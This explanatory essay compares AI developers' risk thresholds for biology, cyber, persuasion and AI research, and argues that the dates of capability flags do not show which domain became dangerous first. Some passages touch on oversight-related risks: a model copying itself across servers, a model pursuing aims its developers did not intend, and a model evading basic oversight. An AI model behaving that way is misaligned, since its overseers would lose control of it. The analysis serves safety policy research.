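# Unequal capability thresholds and the order in which AI risk flags appeared

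## What is a capability flag, and in what order have flags appeared?

A capability flag is a public statement by an AI developer that one of its models has reached a threshold, or that the developer will treat the model as if it had. A threshold is a level of ability that the developer had already marked as dangerous. Developers set separate thresholds for each domain of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and autonomy, which includes AI that does AI research. Flags have appeared at different times in different domains, and readers often take their order as the order in which AI became dangerous in each domain.

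### The frameworks

Capability flags come from documents that developers write themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards than usual for any model that reached one of its thresholds. Anthropic first applied the stronger tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and in its revision notes it describes the February 2026 version as "a comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026).

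OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The version in use since April 2025, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI undertakes not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Critical means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

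Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The company sets an alert threshold below a CCL to identify models that may be getting close to it.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Publication was voluntary at first. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, though they still choose the thresholds themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document to align its practice with that law and with European rules, and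 kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis.

### From threat model to safeguard

A flag comes late in a series of decisions that starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use a model's abilities to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by acting on its own. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. In its threat model for biology, people outside any state programme use an AI system to carry out attacks with known biological or chemical agents.

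OpenAI sets thresholds for a domain only if the threat meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Threats that don't meet all five conditions may be listed as "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level and so cannot produce a flag, however capable the models become.

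The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. The threshold is the ability at which the threat becomes serious. For biology, OpenAI's High threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help towards a known weapon. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools available without it.

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, since that would mean asking novices to build one. Developers instead use stand-ins, such as questions about why a virology experiment failed, and pick a score to serve as a warning sign. Many of these tests are rule-out evaluations. If a model fails even when testers have drawn out its best performance, it is below the threshold. A model that passes may still be below it, because being able to answer questions about laboratory work doesn't mean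 it can guide a novice through that work. Drawing out a model's best performance is also hard. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training could bring out more ability than the testers saw.

At OpenAI, an internal panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and recommends safeguards, and the company's top management can approve or reject its advice. The developer's formal decision is called a determination. It is confirmed if the developer finds that the model has reached the threshold, and precautionary if the developer cannot rule that out and acts accordingly.

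GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received one flag of each kind. Both appear in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical in cyber. In biology, it treated the model as High only as a precaution, after Astra had exceeded the warning scores on three of four tests, and it left open the possibility that laboratory studies with human participants might change this classification.

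Safeguards follow from the determination, and they can be burdensome even when it is only precautionary. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to everything the model did with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power it covers. By 1 September, after further tests, the company had changed its wording to "meets" in *Path to Astra* (2026) and acknowledged that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

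### The four domains

"Biology" is shorthand here for a category of weapons risks that companies define differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN). OpenAI groups biological weapons only with chemical ones and uses its biological tests to cover both, reasoning that biological attacks could do more harm. All three companies worry that a model will help people make weapons they could not have made otherwise.

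Cyber covers finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and running attacks from start to finish. Defenders need most of the same skills, so developers cannot simply train the ability away.

Persuasion means large-scale manipulation, for instance to sway an election. Google DeepMind calls it harmful manipulation. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA list it among their threat models. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025.

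Autonomy has the least settled meaning of the four words. It has covered both self-replication, where a model copies itself across servers, manages its own deployment and earns the money to keep running, and automated AI research, where models do the work of expert researchers and so speed up the making of better models. OpenAI's first framework put both under one heading, "Model Autonomy". In April 2025 the company separated them, keeping thresholds for AI self-improvement and moving self-replication and the ability to carry out long tasks without direction into research categories. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also applies the word to misalignment, its first "autonomy threat model", in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The autonomy flags of November 2026 concern AI research and are not evidence that a model can copy itself and survive on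 its own.

### The record

The earliest flags came from OpenAI's first framework, which used a scale that no longer exists: low, medium, high and critical. A medium rating did not stop a release. GPT-4o received a medium rating for persuasion in August 2024. A month later, o1-preview and o1-mini received a medium rating for biology because, according to METR, they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. Medium ratings for autonomy and for cybersecurity followed in early 2025.

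OpenAI then abolished the two lower levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that April. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that every decent model would by then have rated at least medium, but defends the lower levels as useful for comparing models. OpenAI placed the first models released under the new framework, o3 and o4-mini, below High in all three remaining domains. Within two months, the company had gone from medium ratings in four domains to no flags, although its models had not become weaker.

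The first capability flags that led to stronger safeguards concerned biology. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer.

OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the same safeguards to a general-purpose model in March. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated a whole family of models as High, including the small and cheap ones.

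The AI research flags are odder, because one was raised without any existing model having to reach the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic said it had decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but had called that assessment uncertain.

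An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The November flag came about four months late or somewhat early, depending on whose judgment one accepts.

OpenAI followed within a week, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. In the system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI called it "the first model we are deploying externally" at that level. This wording does not rule out an internal model that reached the level earlier.

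The table gives the main flags in order of date. Quotation marks enclose the developers' own words.

| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Persuasion | Medium (old scale) | rated medium |
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview, o1-mini | Biology | Medium (old scale) | reached, according to METR |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | Autonomy | Medium (old scale) | rated medium |
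| Feb 2025 | OpenAI | deep research | Cyber | Medium (old scale) | rated medium |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Biology | ASL-3 safeguards | could not rule out |
| By June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert threshold, below the CCL | alert |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology | High | treated as |
| Aug 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology | Alert threshold, below the CCL | alert |
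| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High | "treated as" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | Biology and cyber | High | "treating" as |
| 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Astra, before release | Cyber | Critical | "cannot rule out" |
| 1 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Astra, before release | Cyber | Critical | "meets" |
| 3 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology | High | "precautionarily treated as" |
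| 10 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | none; expected future models | AI research | AI research threshold | "have met", quoted by Zinner |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI research | High | "meets", quoted by Mowshowitz |

If the medium ratings and Google DeepMind's alerts are excluded, the table supports the common reading that flags appeared first for biology in 2025, then for cyber in February 2026, and then for AI research in November 2026. The medium ratings on OpenAI's old scale appeared in a different order, with persuasion first, then biology, autonomy, and cyber.

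A threshold is more stringent when a model must be able to do more to reach it. A more stringent threshold produces a later flag, even in a domain where models are already strong. The dates in the table may therefore reflect how capability grew, where developers happened to set their thresholds, or both. The common reading is correct only to the extent that capability explains the order.

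## Why does the order of flags not give the order of capabilities by itself?

When a flag appears depends on capability, the stringency of the threshold, and the developer's caution. Together, stringency and caution can cause a domain where models are more capable to be flagged later than one where they are less capable.

### A model of flag dates

Let c(d,t) be the capability of a developer's best model in domain d at time t. It grows as better models arrive. Let b(d) be the threshold for that domain, and let m(d) be the caution margin, which is how far below the threshold the developer will already raise a flag. A developer has reason to keep a wide margin where a missed danger would cost far more than a false alarm. The flag appears at the first t at which

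estimated c(d,t) + m(d) ≥ b(d)

Suppose capability starts at c₀ and grows by g points a month, and the developer estimates it correctly. The flag then comes after (b − m − c₀) / g months, where b is the threshold and m is the margin. An observer who sees only the date has one equation with four unknowns. A late flag could mean a low starting point, slow growth, a high threshold or a narrow margin.

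The table works through four cases for two domains, A and B, which both gain 2 points a month.

| Case | Start (A / B) | Threshold (A / B) | Margin (A / B) | A flags | B flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ahead, B's threshold higher | 40 / 50 | 60 / 80 | 0 / 0 | Month 10 | Month 15 |
| B ahead, equal thresholds | 40 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 0 / 0 | Month 10 | Month 5 |
| B ahead, margin for A only | 40 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 10 / 0 | Month 5 | Month 5 |
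| A ahead, equal thresholds | 50 / 40 | 70 / 70 | 0 / 0 | Month 10 | Month 15 |

With thresholds of 60 for A and 80 for B, A flags in month 10 and B in month 15, although B is 10 points ahead the whole time. If both thresholds are 60, B flags first. Adding a margin of 10 for A alone then moves A's flag from month 10 to month 5, so the two domains flag together while B is still ahead. The dates from the first case also occur in the last case, where A is ahead. Someone who knew only those dates could not tell which domain was more capable.

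Statisticians call this a first-hitting-time model. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews its uses, from deaths to strikes. A strike, for example, ends when the distance between management's position and labour's shrinks to zero. The average duration is the starting distance divided by the speed of approach, so a long distance closed quickly can give the same average as a short one closed slowly. Lee and Whitmore note that only fine detail in how durations vary between cases can distinguish the two. Flags don't provide that detail, because a developer first reaches a given threshold only once.

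Research on police searches has run into a similar problem. Officers search a driver when they think the chance of finding something is high enough, and researchers want to know whether officers require less suspicion for some groups than for others. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs two settings with the same search rates and success rates. In one, officers search blue drivers at a suspicion of 25 percent and red drivers only at 30 percent, which is the reverse of what the rates suggest. The threshold test estimates suspicion levels and thresholds together. But according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), its estimates are determined partly by the analyst's prior assumptions and the form of the model, "not by the data alone". This is a limitation even with nationwide records of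 traffic stops, and with only a handful of flag dates, the assumptions would determine nearly all of the result.

Psychologists can separate ability from caution in the laboratory. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises signal detection theory, in which a person's report of a faint stimulus depends on their sensitivity and on how much evidence they require before saying yes. Experimenters can calculate both because they know which trials included the stimulus. Nobody has an equivalent record of which AI models were truly above a threshold.

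### The missing common scale

The worked example also depends on 50 points in A meaning the same as 50 points in B. Suppose someone adds 20 to every figure for domain A in the first case. A now starts at 60, has a threshold of 80, and still flags in month 10, but it is ahead of B throughout and the two thresholds are equal. A's capabilities are the same, and only the scale used to measure them has changed. Without a reason to prefer one scale, there is no fact about which domain is ahead.

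Developers' thresholds don't supply such a scale, because they describe kinds of help or harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects several cyber thresholds. Amazon's covers help that would let "a moderately skilled actor" discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The Emirati company G42 refers to automated attacks that could cause "critical damage". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews OpenAI's framework and finds that only the thresholds for AI self-improvement and the High threshold for biology name a baseline that would allow measurement even in theory.

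Test scores would not establish the order of capabilities either. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, explains that an ordinal scale only puts things in order, so any set of labels that preserves the order is equally good. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon admitted that their early intelligence test, created in 1905, gave a ranking, but they treated it as a measure for practical purposes. If scores in biology and cyber are ordinal, they can rank models within each domain, but the distance between a biology score and a cyber score has no meaning.

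School exam designers have tried to link scores from different tests. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares this to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit, where the formula is exact because both scales measure the same thing. Two versions of one exam come close to this. Different exams can sometimes share a scale through an "anchor", a third test that both groups of students take, but the anchor must have the same content as both exams, which no test could do for a virology exam and a hacking exam.

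Even within one subject, linking tests is difficult. In the 1970s, researchers linked eight American reading tests, using about 200,000 students to set the norms, but changes to the tests had made the results obsolete by the time they appeared. When the US Congress later asked whether a single scale could cover all the country's commercial and state achievement tests, the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* concluded that it could not. It added that a formula could convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but that "the resulting scores would be ambiguous". Biology and cyber differ at least as much as reading and mathematics do.

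*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a score depends on the AI model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves those differences unchanged and fits the data equally well, so the researchers had to set one benchmark's difficulty to zero.

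Ho and colleagues' scale gives each model a single capability number, which is useful for comparing models but cannot show which domain is ahead. If a model were much better at hacking than at biology, the imbalance would appear only as errors in the benchmark scores the scale predicts for it. The researchers found errors of this kind in Claude models, which did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

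Another approach uses people as the common reference. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks on 19 scales for mental demands such as knowledge or attention. The original rule of thumb was that each step up a scale cuts the share of people who succeed to a tenth. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against results from school and reasoning tests, using language models to extrapolate to the world's population. They estimated that one step divides the share by about 32 for the volume of material in a task, by 17 for attention and by 5 for knowledge, and hardly changes it for comprehension. Level 4 on one scale was therefore not comparable to level 4 on another. Their correction makes levels comparable across scales, but none of the tests they used covers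 weapons or hacking.

### What could "ahead" mean?

There are at least four more specific senses in which one domain could still be ahead of another, and each has its own difficulties.

A model's capabilities in two domains could be compared by the share of human specialists it outperforms in each, but the result depends on who is counted. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest in which 8,129 human teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. An AI system that solved a single easy challenge would have beaten more than half of the registered teams, but possibly none of the teams that solved anything. The spread of skill also differs between biologists and hackers, so surpassing 90 percent of each group may not take equal ability.

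METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a human expert) that the model completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human working time a "common currency" for very different tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Horizons also doubled about every 3 months in contest mathematics but only about every 20 months in self-driving. Because growth rates differ this much, the order of domains by time horizon can change from one year to the next.

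Task length is a poor measure of capability when longer tasks aren't harder. METR found almost no relation between the length of a video and how well models answered questions about it, probably because longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. The same may be true of laboratory work, where an experiment can take days mainly because cells grow slowly. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

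If capability is measured by uplift, a model is ahead in the domain where it improves people's performance most. This depends on how well people do without the model. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* discusses a trial in which Anthropic set the danger mark at a fivefold improvement and the group without the model scored 25 percent. Five times that score is 125 percent, so a model could reach the mark only if scores could exceed 100 percent. If the unaided group had scored 5 percent, a fivefold improvement would have required a score of only 25 percent.

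Uplift also depends on who receives the help and in what form. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, participants struggled with the harder hacking challenges even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges using AI agents, which carry out the steps themselves. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) point to a significant gap in knowledge about how the growing risk differs with attackers' skill.

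**Expected harm** is the meaning closest to what most people want to know when they ask where AI became dangerous first, but it is also the furthest from capability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, while a biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Motive matters too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But a successful biological attack could be catastrophic. Nobody can estimate these factors well, which is one reason developers use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability "an indirect proxy for risk" in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety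 Frameworks* (2025).

These meanings can disagree about the same model on the same day. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Meaning of "ahead" | Domain A | Domain B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts surpassed | 90% | 60% | A |
| Length of tasks completed half the time | 2 hours | 10 hours | B |
| Uplift to novices, as a ratio | 5% to 20% success: fourfold | 40% to 80% success: twofold | A |
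| Uplift to novices, as a difference | 15 percentage points | 40 percentage points | B |
| Expected harm per year | 1-in-1,000 chance of $5 trillion: $5 billion | 1-in-2 chance of $4 billion: $2 billion | A |

Even uplift alone gives two answers, depending on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. Anyone who claims that AI became dangerous in biology before cyber therefore needs to specify what they mean by "dangerous".

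### Delays from testing and release

So far the model has assumed that a developer notices the crossing as soon as it happens. But developers test particular models at particular times, so a positive test shows only that the crossing happened sometime after the last negative one. Medical researchers call this interval censoring. *A semiparametric Bayesian proportional hazards model for interval censored data* gives the example of a tumour that returns between two check-ups, and calls it naive to date the return to the first positive examination. This practice is still common. *Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes* examined 24 analyses that needed the date at which patients crossed a threshold, and found that none acknowledged the problem.

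OpenAI first gave a High flag for biology to ChatGPT agent. The company's estimate plus its margin had reached the threshold at some point in the three months since it tested o3 and o4-mini.

Gaps between tests matter little if they are short and similar, but *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* warns that they can mislead when they are long or differ systematically between the groups being compared. Suppose both thresholds in the worked example are 60, and the developer tests A every month but B only once a year. B crosses its threshold in month 5 but isn't flagged until month 12, two months after A is flagged. Uneven testing has reversed the order even though the thresholds and margins are the same.

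Test results also depend on which version of a model the testers receive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and sometimes publishes much later or skips a model altogether, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

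The public usually learns of a flag when the developer releases the model. Astra's first cyber flag, however, came before its release and about four weeks before its biology flag. That gap doesn't show which ability Astra acquired first.

### What flag dates can still establish

Flags are more informative within one domain than across domains. If a developer keeps the threshold, the margin and the tests unchanged, a model that reaches the threshold has a higher estimated capability than one that doesn't. This holds on any scale that ranks the models correctly, so it doesn't require a common scale across domains. But the ranking is coarse, because a flag doesn't distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far above it.

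A flag also gives a date by which the developer saw reason to act, though the developer may have seen reason earlier. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes how Anthropic judged that a Claude model had met its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections against both. Anyone counting only the thresholds that models had met would have missed the protections against novel weapons.

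Under some conditions, flags can show which domain is ahead. Suppose A's threshold is more stringent than B's, and the developer uses equal margins and tests both domains at the same time. If A is flagged first, A must be ahead at that point. For example, if the thresholds are 80 for A and 60 for B, with no margins, A has reached at least 80 while B is still below 60. If B is flagged first, either domain could be ahead. The biology flags of 2025 are therefore strong evidence that biology was ahead only if its thresholds were at least as stringent as those for cyber and AI research.

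## How much capability does each domain's threshold demand?

How demanding a threshold is depends on who the model helps, what baseline the developer compares it with, what result must follow, how much the model must do on its own, and what harm the developer is concerned about. Two thresholds can differ on all five points even when a developer gives them the same name.

OpenAI still used the April 2025 wording of its framework when it rated Astra in September 2026, though it had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

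### OpenAI's High level

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" means OpenAI counts only help beyond what the novice could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

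To meet OpenAI's cyber threshold, a model must remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in a real operation. OpenAI doesn't specify a user or a baseline year.

OpenAI rates a model High in AI self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

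The model has a different role in each domain. In biology, a novice helped by the model still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a cyber attacker could leave most of an operation to the model. In AI research, OpenAI looks at the model's total effect on a company of skilled people, which depends on how they use the model as well as on what it can do.

The biological baseline stays at 2021, so a new model can count as High even if older models already give novices the same help. The baseline for cyber is less clear because the threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks. If that means bottlenecks that exist when OpenAI tests the model, a bottleneck that earlier models have removed no longer counts, and a new model as capable as those earlier ones might not reach the threshold.

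*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, criticised the wording of both thresholds. It said the biology threshold left unclear whether a model had to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a suitable background, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. For cyber, the post raised the concern that a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could automate their work, and would therefore stay below High. OpenAI introduces automation with the word "including", so other ways of removing bottlenecks could count, but it doesn't describe any.

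The High level for AI self-improvement has a different purpose from the other two. OpenAI treats it as a sign that AI progress may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made its main investments in safety and security by then, before models reach Critical. OpenAI doesn't describe any severe harm that a model at this level would cause directly. ailabwatch considered the threshold "not too high" because models below it weren't frightening in this respect. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the High threshold for autonomy in OpenAI's first framework too high, but that threshold was worded differently, so the two opinions don't conflict.

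### OpenAI's Critical level

A model reaches the Critical threshold in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

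There are also two ways for a model to reach the cyber threshold. One is to find zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working exploits for them. The model must do this without human intervention, for flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

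For AI self-improvement, Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs. One is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

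Biology is the only domain in which a model can clearly reach Critical by assisting a human expert. The biological threshold therefore demands less autonomy than the others, but perhaps not less knowledge. Developing a new biological weapon takes expertise that very few people have. Anthropic, whose policy has a similar threshold, puts the number of world-leading specialists in the hundreds.

OpenAI's application of the cyber threshold to Astra shows that much also depends on interpretation. ailabwatch had thought that Critical in cyber sounded "extremely high". In its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI described expert assessments in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary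 account full control. Astra also found and used two zero-days during a test built from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

These assessments are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but they covered one browser and one operating system, and the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI judged that the results, together with Astra's benchmark scores, were enough. A developer that insisted on testing many systems first would have raised the flag later, even with the same model and threshold wording.

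### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and AI research

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold resembles OpenAI's High level for biology. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. OpenAI's level requires only "meaningful" help for novices to create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold therefore sets a stricter requirement for the outcome, although "significantly" and "meaningful" may not describe the same amount of help.

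Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is higher. A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, must be able to use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. With its help, the team could design and deploy a weapon whose effects might match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

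The AI research threshold is much higher than the first weapons threshold, which refers to an undergraduate. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model can also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

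To illustrate a doubling in the pace of progress, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power to train a model and better methods make that power three times as effective, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to achieve this, because progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to research effort.

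Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research and the pace it would otherwise expect. A July 2026 revision clarified that progress must actually accelerate. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, the pace is double what it would have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. The same AI model could therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on how fast progress would have been without it.

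An expected doubling is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, and its November flag was based on such an expectation. Google's acceleration threshold is stricter on this point. It applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model that could cause such an acceleration would not meet the threshold until someone had used it to do so.

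Google DeepMind's second threshold for AI research covers models that can fully automate the work of "any team" improving AI capabilities at Google. The cost must be roughly comparable to that of the human team, whereas Anthropic allows up to five times as much. Whether Google DeepMind's threshold is stricter overall depends on whether "any" means every team or just one. Automating every such team would be close to Anthropic's standard of replacing all its researchers, while automating one would require less.

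Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research might be useful. OpenAI's High level, at which models are comparable to assistants, is one such early threshold. An AI research flag from OpenAI can therefore indicate considerably less capability than one from Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind's harm-based thresholds

Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds mainly by the harm that could result. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each critical capability level (CCL) at the minimum capability needed. A model reaches the CCL for CBRN weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The CCLs for cyber and harmful manipulation end with nearly the same words. In all of them, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

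The cyber CCL requires "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks but doesn't specify who the attacker is. The manipulation CCL is more specific about behaviour, requiring that the model be able to change people's beliefs and actions systematically and substantially through conversation in high-stakes situations. Google calls this CCL exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

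Version 3.1 of the framework introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark risks of significant rather than severe harm. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if its help to attackers with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. It reaches the misalignment TCL, which covers stealth and situational awareness, if it understands its circumstances well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

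A TCL is a threshold in its own right, unlike an alert threshold. Among the misuse domains, only CBRN has a TCL, so a biological risk can count at a lower level of harm than a cyber or manipulation risk.

The table compares the thresholds on four of the five points. "Not stated" means that the threshold's wording leaves the point open.

| Threshold | Who the model helps | Baseline | Required result | What the model does alone |
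|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Novices | Tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threat | Gives assistance |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks | Cyber operations at larger scale | Automates attacks or the discovery and use of flaws |
| OpenAI High, AI research | OpenAI's researchers | Their work in 2024 | Impact of one engineer assistant per researcher | Not stated |
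| OpenAI Critical, biology | An expert, or nobody | Not stated | New threat, or full production of a regulated or new one | Assists, or does all the work with equipment |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody | Not stated | Exploits for many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack | All the work |
| OpenAI Critical, AI research | Not stated | Pace in 2024 | Superhuman research agent, or fivefold speed | Fully automated research |
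| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Deployed weapon with catastrophic potential | Gives significant help |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams | AI models of 2023 (example) | Weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Replaces a rare specialist |
| Anthropic, AI research | Anthropic | Pace without much AI help | Research staff replaceable, or double the pace | All research, or enough to double the pace |
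| Google DeepMind CCL, CBRN | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind CCL, cyber | Not stated | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind CCL, manipulation | Not stated | No generative AI | Changed beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | Influences people in conversation |
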